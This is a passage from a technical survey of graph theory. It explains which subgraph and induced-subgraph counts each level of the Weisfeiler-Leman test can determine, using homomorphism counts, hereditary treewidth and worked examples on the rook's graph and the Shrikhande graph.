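For k ≥ 2, the k-FWL update replaces each node of a k-tuple in turn with a node w and keeps the k resulting colours together. It therefore combines information about k + 1 nodes at once, which is the size of the largest bag in a tree decomposition of width k. Lanzinger and Barceló follow a tree decomposition from bag to bag, adding or dropping one node at a time, to show that if k nodes of the pattern share a bag, the stable colour of a k-tuple determines how many homomorphisms send those k nodes to that tuple.

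Cycles show how this works for k = 2. Let $W_\ell(u,v)$ be the number of walks from u to v with ℓ steps. Then

$$W_{\ell+1}(u,v) = \sum_{w} W_\ell(u,w)\, W_1(w,v).$$

2-FWL, unlike 2-WL, can determine this sum because it keeps the colours of (u, w) and (w, v) together. In the decomposition of the six-cycle, u is the image of node 1, and the second entry of the pair moves around the cycle. After six steps, the sum of $W_6(u,u)$ over all u is the number of homomorphisms from the six-cycle. The same recursion works for cycles of every length, so 2-FWL determines their homomorphism counts too.

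### From homomorphisms to copies

Some homomorphisms from a pattern F to a graph G send every node of F to a different node of G, and these correspond to copies of F in G. The others merge nodes of F, so they correspond to copies of smaller graphs. The spasm of F is the set of all graphs that can be made by merging non-adjacent nodes of F, including F itself.

For a four-node path with nodes 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order, there are five possibilities.

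| Merged nodes | Resulting graph | Treewidth |
|---|---|---|
| None | Four-node path | 1 |
| 1 with 3 | Three-node path | 1 |
| 2 with 4 | Three-node path | 1 |
| 1 with 3, and 2 with 4 | Edge | 1 |
| 1 with 4 | Triangle | 2 |

Let inj(F, G) be the number of homomorphisms that keep all nodes apart. Write $P_m$ for the path on m nodes and $K_m$ for the complete graph on m nodes. Sorting the homomorphisms from $P_4$ by the nodes they merge gives

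$$\mathrm{hom}(P_4,G) = \mathrm{inj}(P_4,G) + 2\,\mathrm{inj}(P_3,G) + \mathrm{inj}(K_3,G) + \mathrm{inj}(K_2,G).$$

Similarly, $\mathrm{hom}(P_3,G) = \mathrm{inj}(P_3,G) + \mathrm{inj}(K_2,G)$. The edge and the triangle have no non-adjacent nodes, so for them hom and inj are equal. Solving for $\mathrm{inj}(P_4,G)$ and dividing by 2, since one can read each path in two directions, gives the subgraph-count:

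$$C_S(G,P_4) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{hom}(P_4,G) - \mathrm{hom}(P_3,G) - \tfrac12\,\mathrm{hom}(K_3,G) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{hom}(K_2,G).$$

If we substitute the formulas for the four homomorphism counts and use $\sum_v d_v^2 = \sum_{uv \in E}(d_u + d_v)$, we get the earlier formula for four-node paths, including its correction for triangles.

For the two triangles, the weighted sum is 24 − 24 − 6 + 6 = 0. For the six-cycle, it is 24 − 24 − 0 + 6 = 6. Only the third term, which comes from the triangle, differs. The other three terms come from trees, so 1-WL determines them in every graph.

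Labels can remove the triangle from the spasm. If the end nodes of the path have different labels, no homomorphism merges them, and every remaining graph in the spasm is a tree. 1-WL can therefore count the path labelled red, white, white and blue. It can also count the path labelled white, white, white and blue, in which nodes 1 and 3 can merge, because the merged graph is still a path.

### Sums for other patterns

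The same calculation works for every pattern:

$$C_S(G,F) = \sum_{H \in \mathrm{spasm}(F)} \alpha_H\, \mathrm{hom}(H,G),$$

where the coefficients $\alpha_H$ depend only on F. None of them is zero. The coefficient of H is positive if H has an even number of nodes fewer than F, and negative if the number is odd. Different ways of merging F into H therefore contribute with the same sign and cannot cancel. Curticapean and colleagues take this framework from Lovász and call any fixed, finite weighted sum of homomorphism counts a graph motif parameter.

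Induced-subgraph-counts are also sums of this kind. For the three-node path,

$$C_I(G,P_3) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{hom}(P_3,G) - \tfrac12\,\mathrm{hom}(K_2,G) - \tfrac12\,\mathrm{hom}(K_3,G).$$

The induced-subgraph count of any pattern on m nodes is a weighted sum of subgraph counts, taken over the pattern itself and every pattern made by adding edges to it, up to the complete graph on m nodes. The complete graph has treewidth m − 1, the largest of any graph in the sum.

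Whether a pattern's subgraphs can be counted depends on its hereditary treewidth, the largest treewidth of any graph in its spasm. This can be larger than the treewidth of the pattern itself, as it is for the four-node path.

This explains Arvind and colleagues' list of the unlabelled patterns that 1-WL can count. In a star, only leaves can merge, and the result is a smaller star. Two disjoint edges can merge into a three-node path or a single edge. Merging an isolated node with another node adds no edges. Every other pattern either contains a cycle already or has three edges that can merge into a triangle. Three disjoint edges, for example, become a triangle when their ends merge to form a loop.

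Disjoint edges become harder to count as their number grows. Curticapean and colleagues point out that k disjoint edges can merge into any graph with k edges. Some of these graphs have treewidth proportional to k, so no fixed level of the test can count k disjoint edges for every k.

### The main theorem

Lanzinger and Barceló consider any sum

$$\Gamma(G) = \sum_{i=1}^{\ell} \mu_i\, \mathrm{hom}(F_i, G)$$

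in which the patterns $F_i$ are pairwise non-isomorphic, may have labels, and have coefficients $\mu_i$ other than zero. k-FWL determines Γ if any two graphs with different values of Γ also get different colour counts. Their theorem states that the lowest k for which this happens is the largest treewidth among the $F_i$. In the oblivious numbering, the lowest sufficient level is (k+1)-WL for k ≥ 2, and 1-WL for k = 1.

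Half of the proof follows directly from the theorem of Dvořák and of Dell and colleagues. Suppose that every $F_i$ has treewidth at most k. If k-FWL cannot distinguish two graphs, then each $F_i$ has equally many homomorphisms into both, so the two sums are equal.

In this case one can also compute Γ from the colours. Lanzinger and Barceló prove that there is a function θ whose sum over the stable colours of all k-tuples is Γ(G). The same θ works for graphs of every size, whereas Chen and colleagues' argument covers only a finite set of graphs. A network with states that represent the stable colours would only have to apply θ to each state and sum the results, but the theorem does not bound the size of the network needed to compute θ.

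The other half has to show that k-FWL fails if some $F_i$ has treewidth above k. This requires two graphs that k-FWL cannot distinguish but that have different numbers of homomorphisms from $F_i$, and a proof that the other terms of the sum cannot always cancel this difference.

Roberson (2022), in *Oddomorphisms and homomorphism indistinguishability over graphs of bounded degree*, showed that such pairs exist for k = 1 and k = 2. Neuen (2023), in *Homomorphism-Distinguishing Closedness for Graphs of Bounded Tree-Width*, proved that they exist for every k. He concluded that k-FWL can perform the subgraph-count of an unlabelled pattern exactly when the pattern's hereditary treewidth is at most k. Arvind and colleagues had already shown that this condition is sufficient but left open whether it is necessary. Lanzinger and Barceló extended the result to labels and to arbitrary sums, and so also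 to induced-subgraph-counts.

### Constructing the indistinguishable pair

The pairs come from a construction that Cai, Fürer and Immerman introduced in 1992. Start with a connected pattern F.

1. For each node v of F, create one new node (v, S) for every set S that contains an even number of the edges at v.
2. Join (v, S) to (w, T) if v and w are adjacent in F and the edge vw belongs to both S and T or to neither.
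3. For a second graph, the twisted one, choose a node u of F and use sets of odd size at u. Leave everything else as it is.

If F is a triangle, each node has two edges, so S is either empty or contains both. In the first graph, the three nodes with empty sets form one triangle and the three with full sets form another. In the twisted graph, each set at u contains a single edge. Each of the two nodes made from u is then adjacent to one node with an empty set and one with a full set, which links all six nodes into a cycle. The two triangles and the six-cycle are the simplest case of this construction.

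Roberson proves that F always has more homomorphisms into the first graph than into the twisted one. Dropping the sets S from a homomorphism leaves a map φ from F to itself, so one can count the homomorphisms for each φ separately. Choosing the sets for a given φ means solving a system of linear equations modulo 2. For the first graph, all right-hand sides are 0, so the system always has a solution. For the twisted graph, the system has either the same number of solutions or none.

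When φ leaves every node in place, the twisted system has no solution. A solution would have to assign 0 or 1 to each edge of F so that the values of the edges at each node add up to an even number, except at u, where the total has to be odd. The sum of these totals over all nodes would then be odd, which is impossible because it counts each edge's value twice.

Neuen shows that k-FWL cannot distinguish the two graphs if F has treewidth above k. He uses a game in which cops try to catch a robber on the nodes of F. In each round, one cop leaves a node and announces where to land. Before the cop lands, the robber may run along any path that avoids the other cops. Seymour and Thomas proved in 1993 that k + 1 cops can catch the robber exactly when F has treewidth at most k. On a triangle, for example, two cops always fail, because the robber can run to the node the moving cop just left.

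The twist can move in the same way. Moving it from u to another node along a path of F gives an isomorphic graph and affects only the new nodes that belong to that path. k-FWL can compare at most k + 1 nodes of each graph at a time. If k + 1 cops cannot catch the robber, moving the twist by the robber's strategy keeps it away from the nodes under comparison. The two graphs differ only at the twist, so the test never finds a difference.

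If F is disconnected, the proof applies the construction to one connected component of high treewidth, then adds the same separate graph to both results so that the other components of F have homomorphisms too. In Lanzinger and Barceló's labelled version, (v, S) has the label of v, and each edge has the label of the edge it came from. The equations do not change, because labels only restrict which maps φ are possible.

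### Why the terms cannot cancel

If Γ contains several patterns of high treewidth, their homomorphism counts may differ between two particular graphs while the weighted differences add up to zero. A lemma by Seppelt (2023), in *Logical Equivalences, Homomorphism Indistinguishability, and Forbidden Minors*, shows that the sum is nonzero for at least one pair of graphs.

Assume that k-FWL determines Γ, and let G and H be any two graphs that k-FWL cannot distinguish. For each pattern F in the sum, with coefficient $\mu_F$, define

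$$x_F = \mu_F\big(\mathrm{hom}(F,G) - \mathrm{hom}(F,H)\big).$$

Since Γ(G) = Γ(H), the numbers $x_F$ add up to zero. To show that each of them is zero, Seppelt changes their weights by means of a third graph K. The nodes of the product G × K are pairs of a node of G and a node of K, and two pairs are adjacent if their entries are adjacent in both G and K. A homomorphism into the product consists of one homomorphism into each factor, so

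$$\mathrm{hom}(F, G \times K) = \mathrm{hom}(F,G)\,\mathrm{hom}(F,K).$$

Every pattern of treewidth at most k therefore has equally many homomorphisms into G × K and H × K, so k-FWL cannot distinguish these products either. By assumption, Γ has the same value for both, which means that

$$\sum_F \mathrm{hom}(F,K)\, x_F = 0 \quad \text{for every graph } K.$$

Suppose the only patterns in the sum with treewidth above k are the triangle and the complete graph $K_4$. The other terms are zero because G and H have equal counts for them. Choosing the triangle as K gives $6x_{K_3} + 0 \cdot x_{K_4} = 0$, since $K_4$ has no homomorphism into a triangle. So $x_{K_3} = 0$. Choosing $K_4$ as K then gives $24x_{K_3} + 24x_{K_4} = 0$, so $x_{K_4} = 0$.

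For larger collections of patterns, Seppelt uses a result of Lovász that the matrix of hom(F, K), with all graphs on at most n nodes as both rows and columns, is invertible. Dell and colleagues write this matrix as the product of two triangular matrices. One counts the ways to map a pattern onto a smaller graph, and the other counts the copies of that graph in K. Because the matrix is invertible, every $x_F$ must be zero.

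Since no $\mu_F$ is zero, every pattern in the sum has equally many homomorphisms into G and H. This holds for any two graphs that k-FWL cannot distinguish, so k-FWL determines each homomorphism count in Γ separately. By Neuen's theorem, every pattern in the sum therefore has treewidth at most k.

The largest treewidth t in the sum also determines how long ordinary counting algorithms take. Adding up the terms one by one takes time of order $n^{t+1}$ for a fixed pattern. Curticapean and colleagues show that for t = 2, fast matrix multiplication reduces this to the time needed to multiply two n × n matrices.

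### How large a distinguishing pattern must be

If k-FWL distinguishes two graphs, then some pattern of treewidth at most k separates them, by the theorem of Dvořák and of Dell and colleagues. The theorem does not bound the size of that pattern. Two non-isomorphic graphs on n nodes can always be separated by a pattern with at most n nodes if its treewidth is unrestricted, but the smallest pattern that stays within the treewidth limit can be far larger than the graphs.

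*An Almost-tight Size Lower Bound for Bounded Treewidth Homomorphism-Distinguishability* (Lichter and Vinall-Smeeth, 2026) proves that for every k ≥ 3, some pairs of graphs with on the order of n nodes require a pattern with $2^{\Omega(n^{k/2})}$ nodes to tell them apart. The Ω means that the exponent grows at least in proportion to $n^{k/2}$. The best earlier lower bound was $n^{k/2}$ nodes, and Seppelt had shown that $2^{O(n^{k+1})}$ nodes always suffice. Some differences that k-FWL detects therefore do not show up in any homomorphism counts from small patterns of treewidth k.

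The proof starts from two long grids with k rows each, linked at a series of crossings. An inconsistency similar to the twist can move from one grid to the other at each crossing. A tree decomposition of the distinguishing pattern has to branch at every crossing, so its size grows exponentially with the number of crossings. A compression step then shrinks the two graphs without losing this effect.

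### Variants of the theorem

*Symmetric Algebraic Circuits and Homomorphism Polynomials* (2025) extends the lower bounds to patterns that grow with the graph. *Going deep and going wide* (2025) proves a counterpart of Neuen's theorem for patterns of bounded treewidth and depth, which are relevant when the test runs for only a few rounds.

*Homomorphism Indistinguishability Beyond Graphs* (Aivasiliotis, Roth and colleagues, 2026) studies data in which one relation can link more than two objects, as in the rows of a database table. Treewidth is a poor measure for such data, because a single row with r different entries has treewidth r − 1. The paper instead uses generalised hypertree width, which counts how many rows are needed to cover a bag and equals 1 for a single row of any length. Its version of the test assigns colours to combinations of up to k rows, and it distinguishes two databases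 exactly when some pattern of generalised hypertree width at most k has different homomorphism counts in them.

Treewidth is also high for dense patterns, even very regular ones such as complete graphs. *A Dense Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm for Deciding Bounded-Cliquewidth Homomorphism Indistinguishability* (Curticapean, Neuen and colleagues, 2026) replaces treewidth with cliquewidth, which is at most 2 for every complete graph. Its test colours k-tuples of sets of nodes instead of k-tuples of nodes. For any fixed level of FWL, the new test with k = 2 distinguishes some graphs that FWL at that level does not, but the new test's running time is of order $4^{kn}$ times a polynomial.

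Roberson conjectured that Neuen's theorem has a counterpart for every class of patterns that is closed under disjoint unions and under taking minors (deleting nodes and edges and contracting edges). For any pattern outside such a class, there would be two graphs that the patterns in the class cannot distinguish but that have different homomorphism counts for the outside pattern. Seppelt's lemma would then apply to the class as it does to treewidth. *Distinguishing Graphs by Counting Homomorphisms from Sparse Graphs* (2026) lists planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges, among the classes with this property. A stronger form of the conjecture is false, and *Topological and Geometric Perspectives on Homomorphism Indistinguishability* (2026) cites counterexamples that Kristjánsson published in October 2026.

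## What each level of k-WL can count

For k ≥ 2, k-WL can count a pattern's occurrences as an induced subgraph if and only if the pattern has at most k nodes. It can count the pattern's occurrences as a subgraph, induced or not, if and only if the pattern's hereditary treewidth is at most k − 1. In 2020, researchers knew only part of this.

### Patterns with at most k nodes

Chen and colleagues proved in Theorem 3.7 that k-WL can perform both counts for every pattern with at most k nodes, even before the first iteration. The initial colour of a k-tuple is its isomorphism type, which records the edges and labels among its nodes.

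One can count induced copies of a pattern with k nodes by listing the pattern's nodes in some order and counting the k-tuples whose type matches the list. Each induced copy gives one matching tuple for every symmetry of the pattern (a rearrangement of its nodes that preserves edges and labels), so dividing by the number of symmetries gives the number of copies. For a smaller pattern, one uses k-tuples that repeat the last node. The subgraph-count then follows from the induced counts of all patterns with the same number of nodes.

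For example, 3-WL cannot distinguish the 4×4 rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph, which also has 16 nodes, but 4-WL can. The nodes of the rook's graph, which is the line graph of $K_{4,4}$, are the squares of a 4×4 chessboard, and two squares are adjacent if they lie in the same row or column. The four rows and four columns form eight copies of the complete graph $K_4$, while the Shrikhande graph contains no $K_4$. The nodes of each copy can be ordered in 24 ways, so 4-WL starts with 192 tuples of the corresponding colour in the rook's graph and none in the Shrikhande graph.

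Chen and colleagues left open whether k-WL can count larger patterns. They expected sharper results to be much harder to obtain, and noted that the best-known failure of 3-WL on cycles had required a computer search.

### Induced copies

Lanzinger and Barceló prove that k-FWL, which they call "kWL", can count the induced copies of a pattern if and only if the pattern has at most k + 1 nodes. Since k-FWL is as strong as oblivious (k+1)-WL, the limit for oblivious k-WL is k nodes, for every k ≥ 2.

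The limit comes from $K_m$, which has treewidth m − 1 and always appears in the sum of homomorphism counts for an m-node pattern. No other term can cancel it, because every other graph in the sum has fewer nodes or fewer edges. Counting the pattern therefore requires (m−1)-FWL, which is equivalent to m-WL for m ≥ 3.

Four-cycles in the two 16-node graphs show the difference between the two kinds of count.

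| Pattern | Rook's graph | Shrikhande graph |
|---|---|---|
| Induced four-cycle | 36 | 12 |
| Induced four-cycle with one diagonal | 0 | 48 |
| $K_4$ | 8 | 0 |
| Four-cycle, subgraph-count | 36 + 0 + 3 × 8 = 60 | 12 + 48 + 0 = 60 |

In both graphs, any two nodes have exactly two common neighbours, so each of the 120 pairs of nodes forms the opposite corners of exactly one four-cycle. Every four-cycle has two such pairs, so both graphs contain 60 four-cycles as subgraphs. The number of induced four-cycles also depends on which opposite corners are adjacent, and 3-WL fails to count them.

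For k ≥ 2, recolouring therefore never adds to the patterns whose induced copies k-WL can count, because the initial colours are enough to count every such pattern. Recolouring does add patterns for subgraph-counts, such as the four-cycle, which 3-WL can count only after a round of recolouring. An eight-cycle and two separate four-cycles contain the same number of each induced three-node subgraph, so the initial colours of 3-WL do not distinguish them, but one round of recolouring does.

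### Subgraph-counts

Neuen's criterion for subgraph counts also has to be converted from the folklore numbering. Together with the result on induced counts, it gives the following limits.

| Test | Folklore name | Largest pattern, induced count | Largest hereditary treewidth, subgraph-count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-WL and 2-WL | 1-FWL | 2 nodes | 1 |
| 3-WL | 2-FWL | 3 nodes | 2 |
| 4-WL | 3-FWL | 4 nodes | 3 |
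| k-WL, k ≥ 2 | (k−1)-FWL | k nodes | k − 1 |

Arvind and colleagues give a test for 3-WL and unlabelled patterns that needs no tree decompositions. A pattern has hereditary treewidth above 2 exactly when its nodes can be divided into four groups with at least one edge between every two groups. Edges within a group are allowed. The test works because a graph has treewidth above 2 exactly when it can be turned into $K_4$ by deleting nodes and edges and contracting edges.

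3-WL can count a pattern unless its vertices can be split into four groups with an edge between every pair of groups. Four groups form six pairs, so 3-WL can count every pattern with at most five edges, including five disjoint edges. It cannot count six disjoint edges, because each edge can join a different pair of groups.

Disjoint triangles are a less obvious case. Two triangles have six edges, but they cannot join all six pairs of the four groups. Each triangle touches at most three groups, and if both touch three, they share at least two, so two of their edges join the same pair and some other pair has no edge. Three triangles can cover all six pairs if the first is on groups A, B and C, the second on A, B and D, and the third on A, C and D. 3-WL can therefore count triangles and pairs of disjoint triangles, but not triples of disjoint triangles.

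### Cycles and paths under 3-WL

If we divide the nodes of a cycle into four groups, going once around the cycle traces a closed walk on $K_4$, whose nodes stand for the groups. The walk has at most as many steps as the cycle has edges, since an edge inside a group adds no step. 3-WL cannot count the cycle if some division gives a walk that uses every edge of $K_4$.

The shortest closed walk that uses every edge of $K_4$ has 8 steps, for example A–B–C–D–A–B–D–C–A. A closed walk enters each node as often as it leaves it, so it uses an even number of steps at each node. Each node of $K_4$ has three edges, so the walk must repeat an edge at all four nodes. Each edge has two endpoints, so the walk needs at least two repeated steps in addition to the six edges.

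An open walk may use an odd number of steps at its first and last nodes, so it needs to repeat only one edge, as in B–C–D–A–B–D–C–A. This walk has seven steps, and a path with seven edges has eight nodes.

3-WL can therefore count cycles and paths with up to seven nodes. It fails for every longer cycle or path, because the additional nodes can join the group of a neighbour. *Local WL Invariance and Hidden Shades of Regularity* (2020) checks the merged graphs of short cycles directly. For cycles of length up to seven, every merged graph can be drawn in the plane with all its nodes on the outer boundary, except for one that consists of three triangles sharing an edge. All these graphs, including the exception, have treewidth at most 2.

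3-WL can count longer cycles in graphs without short cycles. Arvind and colleagues prove that if the shortest cycle in a graph has g nodes, 3-WL determines the number of cycles of every length up to 2g + 1. In molecules with no ring smaller than five atoms, it therefore determines the number of rings of every size up to 11 atoms.

This is because a merged cycle of treewidth above 2 inside such a graph contains a copy of $K_4$ with some edges replaced by paths. The four triangles of $K_4$ become four cycles that together use every edge of the copy twice. Each cycle has at least $g$ edges, so the copy has at least $2g$. As before, a closed walk that covers all these edges needs at least two further steps, so its length is at least $2g + 2$.

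### Fürer's computer count

The failure on eight-cycles was known before the general theorem. Fürer (2017), in *On the Combinatorial Power of the Weisfeiler-Lehman Algorithm*, proved that 2-FWL, and so 3-WL, can count cycles with up to six nodes. To find a cycle that 2-FWL cannot count, he applied the construction of Cai, Fürer and Immerman, starting from $K_4$. This yields two graphs that differ only in a twist. One has eight four-cliques and the other has none, which identifies them as the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph, respectively.

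The twist can move to any of the six edges of $K_4$, so a subgraph that leaves out one of these edges can avoid the twist and occurs equally often in both graphs. The shortest closed walk through all six edges has eight steps, so Fürer knew that the cycle counts could not differ below length eight. A brute-force program then counted the cycles through one node, which was enough because all nodes of each graph are equivalent.

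| Cycle length | Rook's graph | Shrikhande graph |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 32 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | 288 | 288 |
| 6 | 1,248 | 1,248 |
| 7 | 4,032 | 4,032 |
| 8 | 11,952 | 11,688 |

The counts also differ for every length from 9 to 16. They agree at length 7 for this pair of graphs but could differ for another pair, so Fürer left that case open. Arvind and colleagues settled it using hereditary treewidth.

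The difference of 264 can be calculated by hand using the weighted sums from the treewidth theorem. $K_4$ is the only graph in the eight-cycle's spasm with treewidth above 2, so all other terms are equal for the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph. There are 22 ways to merge the nodes of an eight-cycle into $K_4$. Each merges the nodes in pairs and has weight +1. The eight-cycle has 16 symmetries, so the coefficient of hom($K_4$, G) is 22/16 = 11/8. The rook's graph contains 8 copies of $K_4$, each with 24 homomorphisms from $K_4$, for a total of 192. The Shrikhande graph has none, so the difference is 192 × 11/8 = 264.

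The same calculation explains two other differences that Arvind and colleagues report for this pair.

| Pattern | Rook's graph | Shrikhande graph | Coefficient of hom($K_4$, G) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six disjoint edges | 96,000 | 95,872 | 2/3 | 128 |
| Eight-cycle | 11,952 | 11,688 | 11/8 | 264 |
| Eight-node path | 275,616 | 274,560 | 11/2 | 1,056 |

The counts differ by about 2% for the eight-cycle and by less than 0.5% for the other two patterns. A network limited to 3-WL could therefore estimate these counts closely for this pair of graphs, although it could not be exactly right for both.

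### 4-WL and higher levels

4-WL can count every pattern with at most nine edges, including cycles with up to nine nodes, paths with up to ten nodes and up to nine disjoint edges. Merging nodes in such a pattern cannot produce a graph of treewidth above 3, because a graph has treewidth above 3 exactly when deletions and contractions can turn it into one of four graphs, all with at least ten edges. The smallest of the four is $K_5$, with ten edges, and the other three have 12, 12 and 15.

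These limits are exact. Every node of $K_5$ has four edges, so a closed walk can use each of the ten edges once. Merging the nodes of a ten-cycle along this walk produces $K_5$. An 11-node path can also merge into $K_5$ if its two ends merge, and so can ten disjoint edges. Going from 3-WL to 4-WL thus adds only two cycle lengths and three path lengths, but multiplies the number of tuples by $n$.

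At every level, the complete graph $K_{k+1}$ gives an upper limit on the length of the cycles that k-WL can count. It has k(k+1)/2 edges, and k-WL fails once a cycle is long enough to cover them all. If k is even, a closed walk can cover every edge without repeating any, so k-WL fails for cycles with k(k+1)/2 nodes. If k is odd, every node of $K_{k+1}$ has an odd number of edges, so the walk must repeat (k+1)/2 edges and takes (k+1)²/2 steps. This gives cycles with 8 nodes for 3-WL and 18 for 5-WL. From 5-WL on, the first failure might come earlier, because another graph of high treewidth might have a shorter covering walk.

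Arvind and colleagues prove that, for any fixed k, there are only finitely many cycle lengths for which k-WL can even detect whether a graph contains a cycle of that length.

### The lowest sufficient level

In the table, the patterns have no labels and m is the number of nodes in the pattern.

| Pattern | Subgraph-count | Induced-subgraph-count |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | 1-WL | 1-WL |
| Star with s ≥ 2 leaves | 1-WL | (s+1)-WL |
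| Triangle | 3-WL | 3-WL |
| Cycle with 4 to 7 nodes | 3-WL | m-WL |
| Cycle with 8 or 9 nodes | 4-WL | m-WL |
| Path with 4 to 7 nodes | 3-WL | m-WL |
| Path with 8 to 10 nodes | 4-WL | m-WL |
| Complete graph, m ≥ 3 | m-WL | m-WL |
| All connected m-node subgraphs together, m ≥ 3 | m-WL | m-WL |
| m ≥ 3 nodes without edges | 1-WL | m-WL |

The induced copies in the last row are independent sets, which are sets of nodes with no edges between them. For three nodes, a graph with n nodes and e edges has

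$$\binom{n}{3} - e(n-2) + \sum_{v}\binom{d_v}{2} - \text{triangles}$$

independent sets. The formula gives 20 − 24 + 6 − 0 = 2 for the six-cycle and 20 − 24 + 6 − 2 = 0 for the two triangles. 1-WL determines every term except the last.

The row for connected subgraphs needs a separate argument, because adding up many patterns can cancel the complete graph. For example, it cancels when one adds up the induced counts of all patterns on m nodes, since the total is $\binom{n}{m}$, which 1-WL determines. Lanzinger and Barceló show in Proposition 9 that the complete graph does not cancel when one adds up only the connected patterns.

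They use a criterion by Roth and Schmitt. Take m fixed points and go through all sets of edges that connect them, adding 1 for each set with an even number of edges and subtracting 1 for each set with an odd number. The complete graph stays in the sum exactly when the total is not zero, and the total is always (m−1)! or −(m−1)!. For m = 3, three paths have two edges each and one triangle has three, so the total is 3 − 1 = 2. The number of connected induced three-node subgraphs is accordingly

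$$\sum_v \binom{d_v}{2} - 2 \times \text{triangles},$$

which is 6 for the six-cycle and 2 for the two triangles.

For counts of connected subgraphs that need not be induced, the $K_m$ term cannot cancel. Only the subgraph count of $K_m$ contributes to this term, because merging nodes of any other $m$-node pattern leaves fewer than $m$ nodes.

### Computing the count from the colours

When k-FWL can count a pattern, the function θ from Theorem 6 of Lanzinger and Barceló maps the stable colours to the exact count. For k = 2, the colour of the pair (u, v) after one round determines p(u, v), the number of common neighbours of u and v.

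| Pattern | θ for the pair (u, v) |
|---|---|
| Triangle | p(u, v)/6 if u and v are adjacent, otherwise 0 |
| Four-cycle | $\frac14\binom{p(u,v)}{2}$ if u and v are different nodes, otherwise 0 |

The rook's graph has 96 ordered pairs of adjacent nodes, each with two common neighbours, so the first row gives 96 × 2/6 = 32 triangles. It has 240 ordered pairs of different nodes, so the second row gives 240/4 = 60 four-cycles.

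The value of θ for a pair need not equal the number of copies that contain the pair. Fürer's method for counting six-cycles shows why this freedom helps. He splits each six-cycle at two nodes u and v into a path with four edges and a path with two edges. The colour of (u, v) determines the number of such path pairs, but in some pairs the two paths overlap and do not form a six-cycle.

One kind of overlap produces a four-cycle with a diagonal, where u and v are the corners not joined by the diagonal. The colour of (u, v) may not determine how many such figures there are for that pair. But the colour of an edge determines how many have that edge as their diagonal, because an edge whose ends have p common neighbours is the diagonal of $\binom{p}{2}$ of them. Only the total over all pairs matters, so one can subtract the overlaps at the diagonal pairs instead of at (u, v).

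Lanzinger and Barceló note that θ can be computed from colours written out in full, as nested lists and multisets. Implementations replace these with short codes, from which θ is hard to recover. A network modelled on the test has the same problem, because its final layer must learn how each state relates to the count.

### Finding the level for a given pattern

Finding the level of k-WL needed for induced counts only requires counting the pattern's nodes, but for subgraph counts it requires finding the largest treewidth in the spasm. An eight-node pattern has at most 4,140 groupings of its nodes, which a computer can check one by one. But the number grows exponentially, and for a 20-node pattern there are about 45 billion ways to split its nodes into four groups.

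Lanzinger and Barceló prove in Theorem 8 that for any fixed k, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether k-FWL can count a given pattern. Arvind and colleagues had left this question open even for k = 2.

1. Check whether the pattern itself has treewidth at most k, which takes linear time for fixed k. If it doesn't, k-FWL is not sufficient.
2. Take the finite list of minimal graphs with treewidth above k, which exists by a theorem of Robertson and Seymour. For k = 2 the list contains only $K_4$. Write a logical formula stating that some way of merging the pattern's nodes produces a graph that deletions and contractions can turn into a graph on the list.
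3. Evaluate the formula on the pattern. By a theorem of Courcelle, this takes linear time because the first step has bounded the pattern's treewidth.

The result is mainly theoretical, since the constant factors in Courcelle's method grow extremely fast with k.

### The cost of exact counting

t-FWL is the weakest folklore test that can count a pattern of hereditary treewidth t. Its general time bound is larger than that of Curticapean and colleagues' counting algorithm by a factor of order log n, so running the test is not a faster way to count one known pattern. But a single colouring determines the counts of all patterns with hereditary treewidth at most t.

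Fürer noticed a link between k-WL and ordinary algorithms for counting cycles before the theory explained it. An algorithm by Alon, Yuster and Zwick counts cycles with up to seven nodes in the time needed to multiply two n × n matrices. Seven is also the length of the longest cycle that 3-WL can count, because merging nodes of a longer cycle can produce $K_4$. If the cycle length is part of the input, Flum and Grohe's hardness result makes it unlikely that any algorithm can keep the exponent of n in its running time fixed as the cycle gets longer.

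A similar relation holds for hypergraphs, in which one edge can join more than two nodes. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Counting Hypergraph Motifs* (2026) defines two width measures for hypergraph patterns, hereditary fractional hypertreewidth and hereditary adaptive width. If the first is bounded for a class of patterns, they can be counted in a running time whose exponent does not grow with the size of the pattern. If the second is unbounded, no algorithm can achieve this under a standard assumption about the hardness of logical satisfiability problems.

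## Counting long paths after T iterations of k-WL

The limits in the previous section assume that k-WL runs until its colours are stable. One round of k-WL corresponds to one layer of a network, and most networks in use have few layers. Chen and colleagues therefore asked what k-WL can count in a fixed number of rounds. Their Theorem 3.9 states that T rounds of k-WL cannot count induced copies of any unlabelled path with $(k+1)2^T$ or more nodes.

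| Rounds T | 3-WL fails from | 4-WL fails from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 nodes | 5 nodes |
| 1 | 8 nodes | 10 nodes |
| 2 | 16 nodes | 20 nodes |
| 3 | 32 nodes | 40 nodes |

Later results on stable colours have superseded what the theorem says about induced paths, but its proof is still useful because it shows how far information travels in each round.

### The proof

For a path with m nodes, the proof compares two separate m-cycles with a single 2m-cycle. The nodes of the two m-cycles are 1, …, m and 1′, …, m′, and a node p and its twin p′ both have position p. Replacing the edges m–1 and m′–1′ with m–1′ and m′–1 gives the 2m-cycle. For m = 3, these graphs are the two triangles and the six-cycle.

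1. Find a free run. Since m is at least $(k+1)2^T$, the positions contain k + 1 separate blocks of $2^T$ consecutive positions. A k-tuple occupies at most k positions, so it leaves at least one block empty. Let i be the start of the first run of $2^T$ empty positions.
2. Cut and swap. Cut both graphs at position i, and replace every node of the tuple beyond position i with its twin. The new tuple in the 2m-cycle has the same isomorphism type as the old one in the two m-cycles. Two nodes on the same side of the cut are either both swapped or both left alone, so they stay adjacent or non-adjacent. Nodes on different sides can be neighbours only if their positions are 1 and m, because position i is empty. In that case exactly one of them changes to its twin, which is what the crossed edges of the 2m-cycle require.
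3. Follow the rounds. The claim is that a tuple with a free run of $2^t$ positions has the same colour after t rounds as its swapped version. Step 2 proves this for t = 0. Now take a run of $2^{t+1}$ free positions, and replace one entry of the tuple with a node at position q. If q lies outside the first half of the run, that half is still free and the cut can stay where it is. If q lies in the first half, move the cut to q + 1, where $2^t$ free positions begin. Moving the cut does not affect the other entries, since none of them lies in the run. By assumption, the new tuple and its swapped version have the same colour after t rounds.
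4. Compare the multisets. Whether the inserted node changes to its twin depends only on q. As the inserted node runs through all 2m nodes of one graph, its image therefore runs through all 2m nodes of the other. The tuple and its swapped version see the same colours in every position, so they also agree after round t + 1.

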